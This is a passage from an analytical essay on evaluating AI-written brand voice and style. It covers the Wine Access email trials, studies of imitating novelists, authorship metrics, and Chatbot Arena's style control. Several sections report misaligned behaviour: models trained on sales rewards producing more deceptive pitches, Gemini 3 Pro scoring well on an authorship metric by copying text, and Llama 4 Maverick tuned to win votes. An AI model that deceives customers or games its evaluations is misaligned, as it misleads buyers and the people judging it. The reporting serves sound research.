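In the first trial, customers who received no newsletter generated a projected $3.7 million a year, about half of what the writers' group did. The newsletter accounts for the rest, but some of its effect may come from telling people that a particular wine exists and what it costs, rather than from its voice. One of Claude's emails began, "When a 99-point wine appears at $40, you pay attention." That score and price might interest a wine lover however the email was written. The writers opened one of theirs by calling a named Syrah "one of the must-have red wines of the West Coast". Either opening could suit the company, and nobody asked readers which did.

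Random assignment makes the groups of customers comparable, and if every group received the same offers, better wines can't explain a difference in sales between them. But sales may still not depend on voice. To test whether the prose affected sales, the researchers could have added a group that received only the wine's name, score, price and a link. If that group had bought as much as the others, Wine Access would have learned that its prose made little difference, whoever wrote it.

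Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* notes that the AI newsletters also tended to be shorter and brought readers to the "Buy Now" button sooner. Reaching the button sooner could have made up for a weaker voice, leaving sales unchanged. The same article says that a writer reviewed the AI emails, and the registrations put an independent fact-checker in each email group, so customers never saw the model's work without human review.

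The third trial is the hardest to interpret because its sales figures fit two explanations. Claude had the least training in the company's voice and the best sales relative to the writers. Perhaps by 2025 a good model could pick up the voice from a short prompt, or perhaps customers will buy wine from a well-written email in a different voice. Wen and Laporte (2024), in *Experiential Narratives in Marketing*, give some reason to take the second explanation seriously. They found that language models were strong at influencing readers' intention to buy but used a less varied vocabulary than human authors, so copy can persuade people while differing measurably from what a person would write.

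### Nobody complained

The direct claim about voice is based on a lack of complaints or questions. According to Chicago Booth Review, neither customers nor employees outside the project sent any, "suggesting the AI successfully adopted the company's voice".

The absence of complaints does suggest that the emails had no glaring faults. But customers saw only one version of each email, and few people complain to a shop about a change in its writing style. The absence of complaints from employees is stronger evidence, since they know the house style, but how strong depends on how closely they were reading. The researchers could have tested whether people would complain by sending a small group some deliberately off-brand emails, perhaps the clichéd drafts from December 2023. If nobody had complained about those either, the absence of complaints about the real emails would be weak evidence that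 they matched the house style.

Readers might also respond differently if they knew who had written the emails. Lewis (2026), in *Selling Advice*, reproduces the abstract of a paper by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. This may not apply to product copy. Kirkby, Baumgarth and Henseler (2023), in *To disclose or not disclose, is no longer the question*, showed 624 students text from the Adidas website and had them rate the authenticity of the brand voice on a five-point scale. The average was 3.22 when a label credited an AI, 3.15 when it credited a human and 3.24 when there was no label, and the label had no significant effect. The researchers varied the label and the type of text, from a product specification to a chatbot conversation,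 but not the text's source, so the experiment did not test whether a model can write like Adidas.

### Why sales might be enough

Wine Access pays for a voice because it expects the voice to sell wine. If sales hold up and no reader notices a change, the company may have lost nothing it was paying for. An editor might be right that the new emails are subtly wrong by the standards of the old ones, but the company would still need a reason to spend $375,000 a year on the difference. Profit is also harder to dispute than the ratings and style guides in the earlier cases, because people who disagree about what sounds like Wine Access can still agree on how many bottles it sold.

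This argument is strong for an email with a "Buy Now" button but weaker for the bank's reply about a late card, which sells nothing. It also depends on measuring for long enough. A brand voice is supposed to make a company recognisable and trusted over years, and each of these trials lasted about two weeks. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) describes three field experiments with a video game company and over a million users. AI revision raised email open rates by up to 22% and click rates by up to 20%, but its effects on long-term retention varied. A wine retailer could maintain its sales for two weeks and still lose subscribers over a year.

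### Training on what sells

Dubé and Xu used profit mainly to compare finished emails, whereas Meta has used a business outcome as the reward for training a model. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) collected old Facebook ads in which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same image, title and audience. They trained a reward model to give a higher score to the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. They then used reinforcement learning to train an ad-writing model on those scores, with a length penalty because its texts tended to be too long.

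In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had the new model got a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those whose model had only learned to imitate good ads, a relative increase of 6.7%. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal, and say the model doesn't yet address keeping to an advertiser's requested tone. Advertisers chose which suggestions to run, so somebody who knew the brand could still reject an unsuitable one. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they liked its text, though possibly for reasons other than its voice.

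A reward based on sales can also favour false claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had small models write pairs of sales pitches for electronics, let 20 simulated customers choose between them, and trained the models to reproduce the winners. One version also trained them to predict the customers' comments. A Llama model trained that way won 55.9% of contests against its untrained self, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Real people also preferred its pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% rise amounts to about three extra misleading pitches in a thousand. Deception also didn't rise in step with sales, since a Qwen model's rate of misrepresentation went from 0.91% to 1.43%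 with almost no gain in sales. Even so, the fact-checkers at Wine Access were a sensible precaution.

### Asking people about brand fit

A direct test of the newsletter's voice would have used readers who knew it, such as long-standing subscribers and staff from outside the project. They would have read emails about the same wine without knowing who wrote them. Some of the emails would have come from a rival shop, to check whether the readers could recognise Wine Access. The researchers would also have needed to compare the three writers with one another. If readers could easily tell them apart, the company's voice was a range of styles, and a model whose emails fell within that range could fairly be said to have captured it.

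In *Sound Like Me*, Edelman and Ngwe tested a Microsoft Outlook feature that drafts messages in a user's own style, based on their sent mail. Users praised the drafts as clearer and more concise, and as something they "couldn't have said better" themselves. But a draft that improves on someone's writing has to some extent stopped resembling it. A panel asked whether an email "sounds like Wine Access" might likewise approve the emails it enjoyed most, so the question would need careful wording.

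In *Aegix Pulse*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) had people score AI marketing copy for brand fit. They tested their company's writing tool on 96 invented social media tasks for 12 fictional brands. A model judge scored each post from 1 to 5 for consistency with the brand's profile, which covered its positioning, tone and rules on wording. Giving the writing model that profile raised the average score from 4.18 to 4.33, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. The judge was fairly consistent when it scored the same posts three times, with a weighted agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

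Two human reviewers then scored the posts from 24 of the tasks. Their weighted kappa for brand consistency, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0, meaning they agreed no better than chance. After a third reviewer settled the largest disputes, the brand profile appeared to lower the human scores for brand consistency by 0.06 points. Examples of the brand's past successes, the closest equivalent to Wine Access's high-revenue newsletters, lowered the judge's scores by 0.06 and raised the human scores by 0.24. All these differences, except perhaps the judge's original gain, are small enough to be noise.

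The human reviewers may have agreed so little partly because the brands were invented, so no reviewer could know them as a subscriber knows Wine Access. Zhao and colleagues plan to write clearer scoring criteria and calibrate their reviewers. That should raise the kappa but, as with the bank's coached employees, a higher kappa alone wouldn't show that the reviewers were judging the brand's voice.

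## Imitating an author's voice, judged by experts and ordinary readers

Researchers have asked readers to judge imitations of novelists, a kind of test nobody ran on the Wine Access emails. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people compare two imitations of the same author without knowing who or what had written them. The study was mainly about copyright and whether AI imitations could compete with the books that models learn from. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

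### Fifty authors and two kinds of AI

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate these authors in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style by doctoral students in literature, and a summary of a real passage by the author. The imitation had to cover the same content as that passage.

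In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as the writers. In the fine-tuning condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to reproduce the passage from its summary. The training data excluded the author's original passage used in the test. The training instructions gave only a length, the content and the author's name, and did not describe the author's style.

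The 28 writers then served as expert judges, but none judged their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. The judges compared 240 pairs of imitations, each with one by a human and one by an AI, and made 10,920 judgements. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it. For writing quality, they saw only the pair and chose the better imitation.

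### Reading the odds ratios

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. After fine-tuning, the experts chose the AI passage as the more faithful one with a probability of 0.74, so the odds were 0.74/0.26 for the AI passage and 0.26/0.74 for the human one. The odds ratio divides the first figure by the second:

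$$\text{OR} = \frac{0.74/0.26}{0.26/0.74} \approx 8.1$$

The published odds ratio is 8.16, and the small difference comes from rounding. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human writer. Choosing one passage always means rejecting the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds and can make a preference look stronger than it is. A ratio of 8.16 means that experts picked the AI passage about three times in four. The table gives both odds ratios and percentages, with the prompting percentages calculated from the odds ratios.

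| Judges and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: AI chosen | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

### Where the two groups disagreed

With prompting alone, the experts judged the AI passages worse on both fidelity to the author's style and writing quality, while the general readers had no significant preference on fidelity and preferred the AI passages on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The gap between the groups shrank from about 22 percentage points to 6 on fidelity, and from about 30 to 12 on quality, but it remained statistically significant.

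The experts also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. In the prompting condition, Fleiss' kappa for fidelity was 0.58 among experts and 0.10 among general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI, two experts would have agreed on roughly 83% of pairs and two general readers on about 55%, close to the 50% expected from random choices. The experts still agreed after fine-tuning. Their kappa for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, and their kappa for fidelity fell only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54.

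Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons the experts and an earlier sample of 131 lay judges gave for their choices. The lay judges tended to mention flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. If a company's brand team reads like the experts and its customers read like the lay judges, a prompted model could please the customers with writing the brand team would reject.

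After learning that they had often preferred AI writing, many of the experts told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they no longer trusted their own judgement. That seems too harsh, because they still largely agreed on which passage was better, even though they could no longer use quality to tell human writing from AI writing.

### Learning a voice without describing it

In the experiment, experts mostly rejected imitations from models that were given 20 excerpts and a description of the author's style written by specialists. They mostly preferred imitations from models trained on the author's books without a description. A company that has never managed to write a good voice guide might therefore still be able to teach a model its voice by training it on the company's best writing.

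The prompt contained both a description and examples, so the study did not cleanly compare the two. The fine-tuned models had far more examples, and training on them changed the models themselves. GPT-4o also corrected these models' grammar and awkward phrasing, and the researchers regenerated passages that left out required content or copied the author's text. The human writers worked from 20 excerpts rather than the complete works. To separate the causes, the researchers could have added one group of models that received only the description and another that received only the excerpts.

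In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules for doing so. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and it could explain why a voice is easier to learn than to describe. A copywriter's ability to spot an off-brand sentence may be tacit knowledge, which a new colleague would have to pick up from examples.

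Some of the results fit this account. The experts agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, as expected if they shared a skill, and the models learned from passages that nobody had annotated with rules. But the experts could also explain a good deal of their judgment. In one comparison, two of the three experts independently objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. In the prompting condition, experts were less likely to choose passages that detection software rated as more AI-like, and clichés, which anyone can write a rule against, accounted for about 16% of that effect. Clichés and two other measured features together explained about a quarter of it, so the rest could be tacit knowledge or features that nobody measured.

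It is also possible that fine-tuning removed the habits that make text sound like AI without teaching the models much about each author. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. This could explain much of the experts' change of mind. It does not explain the general readers' choices well, because they had not marked down AI-sounding passages, yet they chose the AI as more faithful 80% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 51%. The models probably learned something about the individual authors. A stricter test would have included imitations from a model trained on the wrong author's books, to check that readers were responding to Han Kang's voice and not to the sound of literary fiction in general.

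### From a novelist to a company

The 450-word limit matters less for brand writing than for novels, since many emails are shorter. It is a bigger concern that a company's voice must stay consistent across thousands of messages, while the fine-tuning results rest on 30 AI passages, one from each fine-tuned model.

Novelists also leave far more text to learn from than most customer-service teams could supply. The researchers had two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami, and found no link between the amount of training text and readers' preference for the AI. That is encouraging for companies with small archives, but even the smaller set was two whole books. Four hundred customer-service replies of 50 words each come to 20,000 words, less than half of a short novel. GPT-4o's original training may also have covered these famous authors, and it is unlikely to have covered a particular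 bank's letters as well.

A novel usually has one author, while a brand voice often comes from many people. The Wine Access model, for example, learned from a writing team's newsletters. Training on several writers' work could teach a model what they have in common, or produce an average that sounds like none of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test this, but research on ordinary writers gives some idea of how much consistency matters.

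### Imitating ordinary writers

Researchers who study ordinary writers often replace human judges with authorship-recognition models. These programs convert a text into a long list of numbers, and their developers train them to give similar lists to texts by the same person. A common choice is LUAR, which learned from millions of Reddit posts. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, $u$ and $v$, is the cosine of the angle between them:

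$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used LUAR to test six models available in January 2026. They found that a distance of about 0.26 best separated pairs of Amazon reviews by the same person from pairs by different people. They picked the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, showed each model three reviews by one of them, and asked it to review a different type of product in that reviewer's style. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the reviewer's own writing was below the 0.26 threshold. Five of the models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded at most 3% of the time with either of two prompts.

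Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. With the simpler prompt, its output contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the sample reviews, while a comparison of the reviewers' own texts with each other found 58. It once reused a reviewer's joke almost word for word, replacing a brand name with "the off-brand torture device". Telling it not to copy reduced the exact matches only to 690. A developer who used LUAR's score as a reward would risk teaching a model to copy.

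Gupta and Ishihara also found that reviewers with less consistent styles were harder to imitate. The rank correlation between inconsistency and distance from the target was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 for Claude, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The pattern held even among 100 people chosen for their consistency. A brand voice shared by several writers probably varies more, which would make it harder to imitate from a few samples.

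### What authorship-recognition models miss

Authorship-recognition models partly respond to what a text is about. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, had six models imitate 400 journalists, email writers, bloggers and forum users. They trained software to judge whether two texts had the same author, and used it to compare each imitation with the real text it was based on. When GPT-4o wrote news articles from a content summary and five samples of the journalist's work, the software judged 95% of them to be by the same person as the real article. It judged the same of 93% of articles written from the summary alone, so the high score is very weak evidence that GPT-4o matched the journalists' style. On blogs, the samples raised the figure from 8% to only 19%. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

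*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) describes a more direct check. A classifier matched abstracts to their authors 53.2% of the time, and still managed 31.0% when the researchers replaced the abstracts with neutral versions covering the same content. A bank testing replies for its brand voice could get a misleadingly good score in the same way, because any two replies about late cards will share much of their content.

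Authorship scores may also penalise machine-written text for traits that readers don't care about. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) had a model imitate 50 bloggers and used LUAR to measure how similar the results were to the bloggers' own writing. Texts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and texts by different bloggers 0.626. The model's imitations scored only about 0.50 against their targets, lower than the average for two different bloggers. On this measure, giving the model five samples (0.508) had no clear advantage over giving it a written description of the style (0.502), and both barely improved on giving it nothing (0.484).

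In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), Sawant argues that LUAR was doing more than detecting AI, because it could also identify which blogger a text imitated. The score could still combine a real signal about the author with a large penalty for machine-like habits. The general readers in the novelist experiment didn't mind such habits, so customers might accept text that scores badly on LUAR. Sawant did not collect human judgements, which would have shown whether readers noticed the gap.

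Sawant also tried a model judge, which read each blogger's posts and wrote five yes-or-no questions about their style. The bloggers' own posts passed 42.7% of the questions, while imitations based on a written description passed 54.2%. The imitations scored higher because a model had produced both the description and the questions by summarising the same author's posts. When the judge repeated the process for ten of the bloggers, its lists of traits overlapped by only 22% on average. A bank would have the same circularity problem if it put its voice guide in the prompt and had a judge grade the replies against that guide. The replies could score well even if the guide had missed what makes the bank's best writing sound like the bank.

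In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested measures of style by asking which of two texts was closer in style to a third. StyleDistance, a model built to recognise style, was right 93% of the time when the wrong answer was a different kind of writing, such as a news story instead of a blog post. It was right 67% of the time when the choice was between two authors of the same kind of text. When a model had written both texts, one with a sample of the author's work and one without, StyleDistance picked the text written with the sample only 58% of the time. This last comparison is the closest to what a company needs when checking whether its examples have improved a model's writing. The low figure may be partly due to the model that wrote the texts, since seeing a sample doesn't guarantee a closer imitation.

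Human judges find these comparisons difficult too. In a small study by Jangra and colleagues, people agreed 64% of the time on style and 78% on content. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) reports a larger test of a system meant to make students harder to identify from their writing. Twenty-four students judged which of two rewrites sounded more like the original writer. They favoured the new system over every alternative, but their agreement was only 0.30 on a measure that corrects for chance and is suited to cases when most verdicts go the same way.

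## Human votes on chatbot answers

Unlike the readers who judged imitations of novelists, people who rate chatbot answers usually have no reference text to compare them with. They see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and they often have to decide for themselves whether to reward clarity, warmth or brevity. Developers collect these choices in large numbers, because almost anyone can make them about almost any request, and convert them into rewards for training. Public voting sites use such choices to rank models.

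### From choices to scores

The standard conversion is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, $r$, and assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The loss for the bank's reward model was the negative logarithm of this probability.

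Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer the bank's plain reply to its stiff one. The plain reply's score is then higher by $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.10. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the stiff reply to a jokey one, the stiff reply's score is higher than the jokey one's by $\ln(0.60/0.40)$, or about 0.41. The plain reply is therefore about 1.5 above the jokey one, and the formula predicts that it would win 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. A leaderboard uses the same calculation but gives each model a single score for all its answers. Voting sites often use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

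A score difference, like a low kappa, does not show whether the 25 dissenters voted carelessly or firmly preferred the stiff reply. If they firmly preferred it, a model trained on the majority's choice would keep sending some customers a reply they like less.

### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such disagreements in two collections of human ratings. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether they preferred one significantly, slightly or not at all. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the two answers' scores as a preference.

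The researchers counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters preferred different ones, but left out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had excluded the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it would have seen less disagreement than there was among the raters.

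The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories, and one pair could have several causes. Four categories concerned refusals, which mattered mainly in MultiPref. The table shows how often the other six applied.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
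| Complexity: how much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| A request with more than one sensible meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Factual errors and other faults | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer went through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person. Both lengths are acceptable. Earlier research found that raters favour longer answers on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be.

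The exact percentages deserve some caution. The researchers drew up the categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them then labelled another 50 from each to check that they applied them consistently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6, so even the causes of disagreement were partly a matter of judgement. But verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets, and errors explained only a minority of the disputes. That is hard to reconcile with the usual practice of taking a majority vote and treating dissenters as noise.

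### Predicting a spread of opinions

Standard reward models seemed to learn little about which pairs of answers were controversial. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, then tested it on new pairs. When raters agreed, its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. When some raters significantly preferred one answer and some the other, the gap was still 1.34. When most raters had called a tie, it was 0.86. A gap near zero would have been more appropriate in both of these cases. Training on every rater's verdict instead of the majority's did not solve the problem.

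The researchers then built reward models that predict a range of opinions. One predicts each answer's average score and its variance, a measure of how much raters are likely to disagree. Another predicts what share of raters would give each score from 1 to 5. If half the bank's raters would give a chatty reply 5 and the other half 1, its average is 3, the same as for a bland reply that everybody scores 3. These models can tell the two replies apart because they also predict how spread out the scores are.

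The researchers measured how well the models detected disputes with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more likely to be disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 when the researchers treated a small gap between two rewards as a sign of dispute. The best models that predicted a spread scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, a gain of about 0.16 on each.

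The gain shows that disagreement is partly predictable, which it wouldn't be if it came only from careless clicking. The model is still a weak detector of disagreement, since a score of 0.648 means it would put the wrong pair first about 35% of the time. Predicting variance did not reduce accuracy at picking the preferred answer, which stayed at about 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. No model could have come close to 100% on that test, because the raters often disagreed with one another.

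Model judges had the same fault as the standard reward models. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs where people agreed and in 76% of those where they were most divided. A developer who relied on the judge would conclude that one answer was better even when the raters were divided. Later work has paid more attention to individual users. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) lists several new benchmarks, including PersonalLLM and PersonaMem, that test how well models adapt to them.

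### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The best-known public ranking of chatbots based on human votes is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

By 2024 the researchers who ran the site suspected that some models were winning votes through presentation. They had reason to worry. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had shown people and model judges deliberately flawed answers and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than ones that were too short or had bad grammar. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

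$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores. Each $z$ is a difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, bold phrases or lists. Each $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on the vote, estimated from all the votes. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the $\gamma$ for length accounts for that tendency, and the models' scores no longer include it.

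The difference in length is relative:

$$z_1 = \text{normalised}\left(\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}\right)$$

Before normalising, the length measure is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and none of the three for formatting exceeded 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, an advantage of about 43 points on the chess rating scale.

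The table shows how some models' positions moved. Models can share a position when the votes do not clearly separate them.

| Model | Before | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini dropped 12 places and Claude 3 Opus rose six, while the top model kept its position. Presentation had therefore affected the middle of the ranking.

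The calculation cannot show that longer answers won *because* they were longer. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and style control would then remove some credit the model deserved. The coefficients also depend on which features the formula includes. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the formula included only formatting, but it fell to 0.031 once the researchers added length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational and hoped to run randomised trials. A trial could measure the effect of headings by showing voters the same answer with and without them.

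### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which quickly took second place on LMArena, as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported. But the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer. Meta's announcement, which Willison also reproduced, had attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Meta had therefore disclosed that the versions differed, but readers could easily have missed this, and Meta did not explain there what it had tuned the experimental version to do.

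LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. Its answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The released version ranked well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on LMArena, according to AI News' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap between their results does not measure how many votes were due to the emoticons. Voters saw the answers and liked them, so they were not tricked. People who used the leaderboard to choose a model were misled, because the model they got wrote differently from the one that had earned the score. Meta's tuning also shows that a developer can tune a model to win votes. Style control already existed, but the 2024 version had no term for emoticons. In April 2025, LMArena's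 *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and sentiment, from very negative to very positive, after noting that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive.

A developer can also gain votes without specially tuning a model. Arena's *FAQ* explains that companies test unreleased variants under codenames, and that a variant's score becomes public only if the company releases it and it meets the site's rules. If ten variants are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Since September 2025, the site has marked scores from prerelease testing as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The fresh votes should correct much of the error due to luck, but they will not remove an advantage from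 a style voters like.

### What Arena does now

Arena still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and keeps adding terms to it. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of contest, in which a person chatting with one model sees answers from two. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, and it now corrects for both. Arena does not say what caused the second preference, but voters may have liked a consistent voice, since models from one company may write alike. A company with a brand voice would want to keep that effect in the scores.

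In August 2025 the site went back to the plain formula for its search leaderboard after noticing that response style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

Arena has also started to check facts directly. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* presents this as another response to the worry that people will choose an incorrect answer because it is well presented. In the version launched in July 2026, Arena gives factual accuracy a default weight of 25% alongside people's preferences. Style control estimates the effect of presentation and subtracts it. Checking for errors is a more direct way to reward correct answers, because it doesn't penalise a long answer for being long.

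The same month, Arena introduced AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of votes that can rank a new model in under an hour. For models released after its training data ended, AutoEval's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. It can often mispredict individual votes and still reach that figure, because errors in both directions largely cancel over thousands of comparisons. Arena acknowledges that votes contain "genuine ambiguity", since users value different qualities, and says ties need explicit treatment.

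### Style as distortion and style as the aim

Style control depends on a decision about what a ranking should measure. A person choosing a model to write software may not care how many headings its answers have, so it makes sense to remove the effect of headings for them. LMSYS conceded that what counts as a distortion is "to some extent up to our interpretation". A company buying a model to write in its brand voice would not treat style as a distortion, because it can supply the facts itself and wants to know how well the model will express them.

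If the bank put its two replies about the late card to a vote, the 2024 version of style control would adjust only for the stiff reply's 11 extra words, since neither reply has headings, bold text or lists. Any effect of "We're sorry", the active verbs and the everyday vocabulary would count towards the model's score as if it were substance. A style-controlled ranking therefore still rewards a good deal of style, but the style is what the site's voters like, and they haven't been asked what suits the bank.

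The bank could apply the same formula to its own replies. It could write several versions of each reply with identical facts, ask people who know the bank to choose between them, and estimate the effect of each feature of style. This time the $\gamma$ coefficients would be the useful result, because the bank could use them to learn, for instance, whether an apology at the start helps more than one at the end. But the method would cover only the features the bank had thought of and could count.

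An average coefficient can also hide disagreement. A $\gamma$ near zero for headings could mean that nobody cares about them, or that half the voters like them and half dislike them just as much. The findings on verbosity and format in *Diverging Preferences* make the second explanation credible.

### One average or many

The simplest argument for averaging votes into a single preference is that it uses all the data. Each person casts few votes, some of them carelessly, and pooling everyone's votes cancels much of the resulting error. A chatbot also needs a default manner for users whose preferences are unknown. People's preferences also overlap a good deal. The economist Caoui models demand for language models, allowing tastes to vary between users. He attributes 61% of the estimated welfare gain for the average user to improvements in the models' intelligence; for coding, the share is 71%.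 If people mostly want a capable model, an average captures most of what they want.

Averaging votes works worst when users have firm, opposing tastes. If 60% of users always prefer the 53-word answer about necklaces and 40% always prefer the 356-word one, the short answer gets the higher reward. A model trained hard enough on that reward will write short answers for everyone, including the 40%. A compromise may be no better, since a 200-word answer could annoy both groups.

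Sometimes customers' votes don't produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of customers rank the bank's replies, from best to worst, as brief, plain, chatty, another third as plain, chatty, brief, and the rest as chatty, brief, plain. Brief then beats plain, plain beats chatty, and chatty beats brief, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three styles the same score and wrongly predicts an even split in every contest. Tied scores therefore don't always mean that customers are indifferent, though nobody has shown that real customers are divided so neatly.

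In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of the 115 people in an early Chatbot Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry method and 0.43 with Elo, the system used for chess ratings. They conclude that a global leaderboard is actively misleading for most users.

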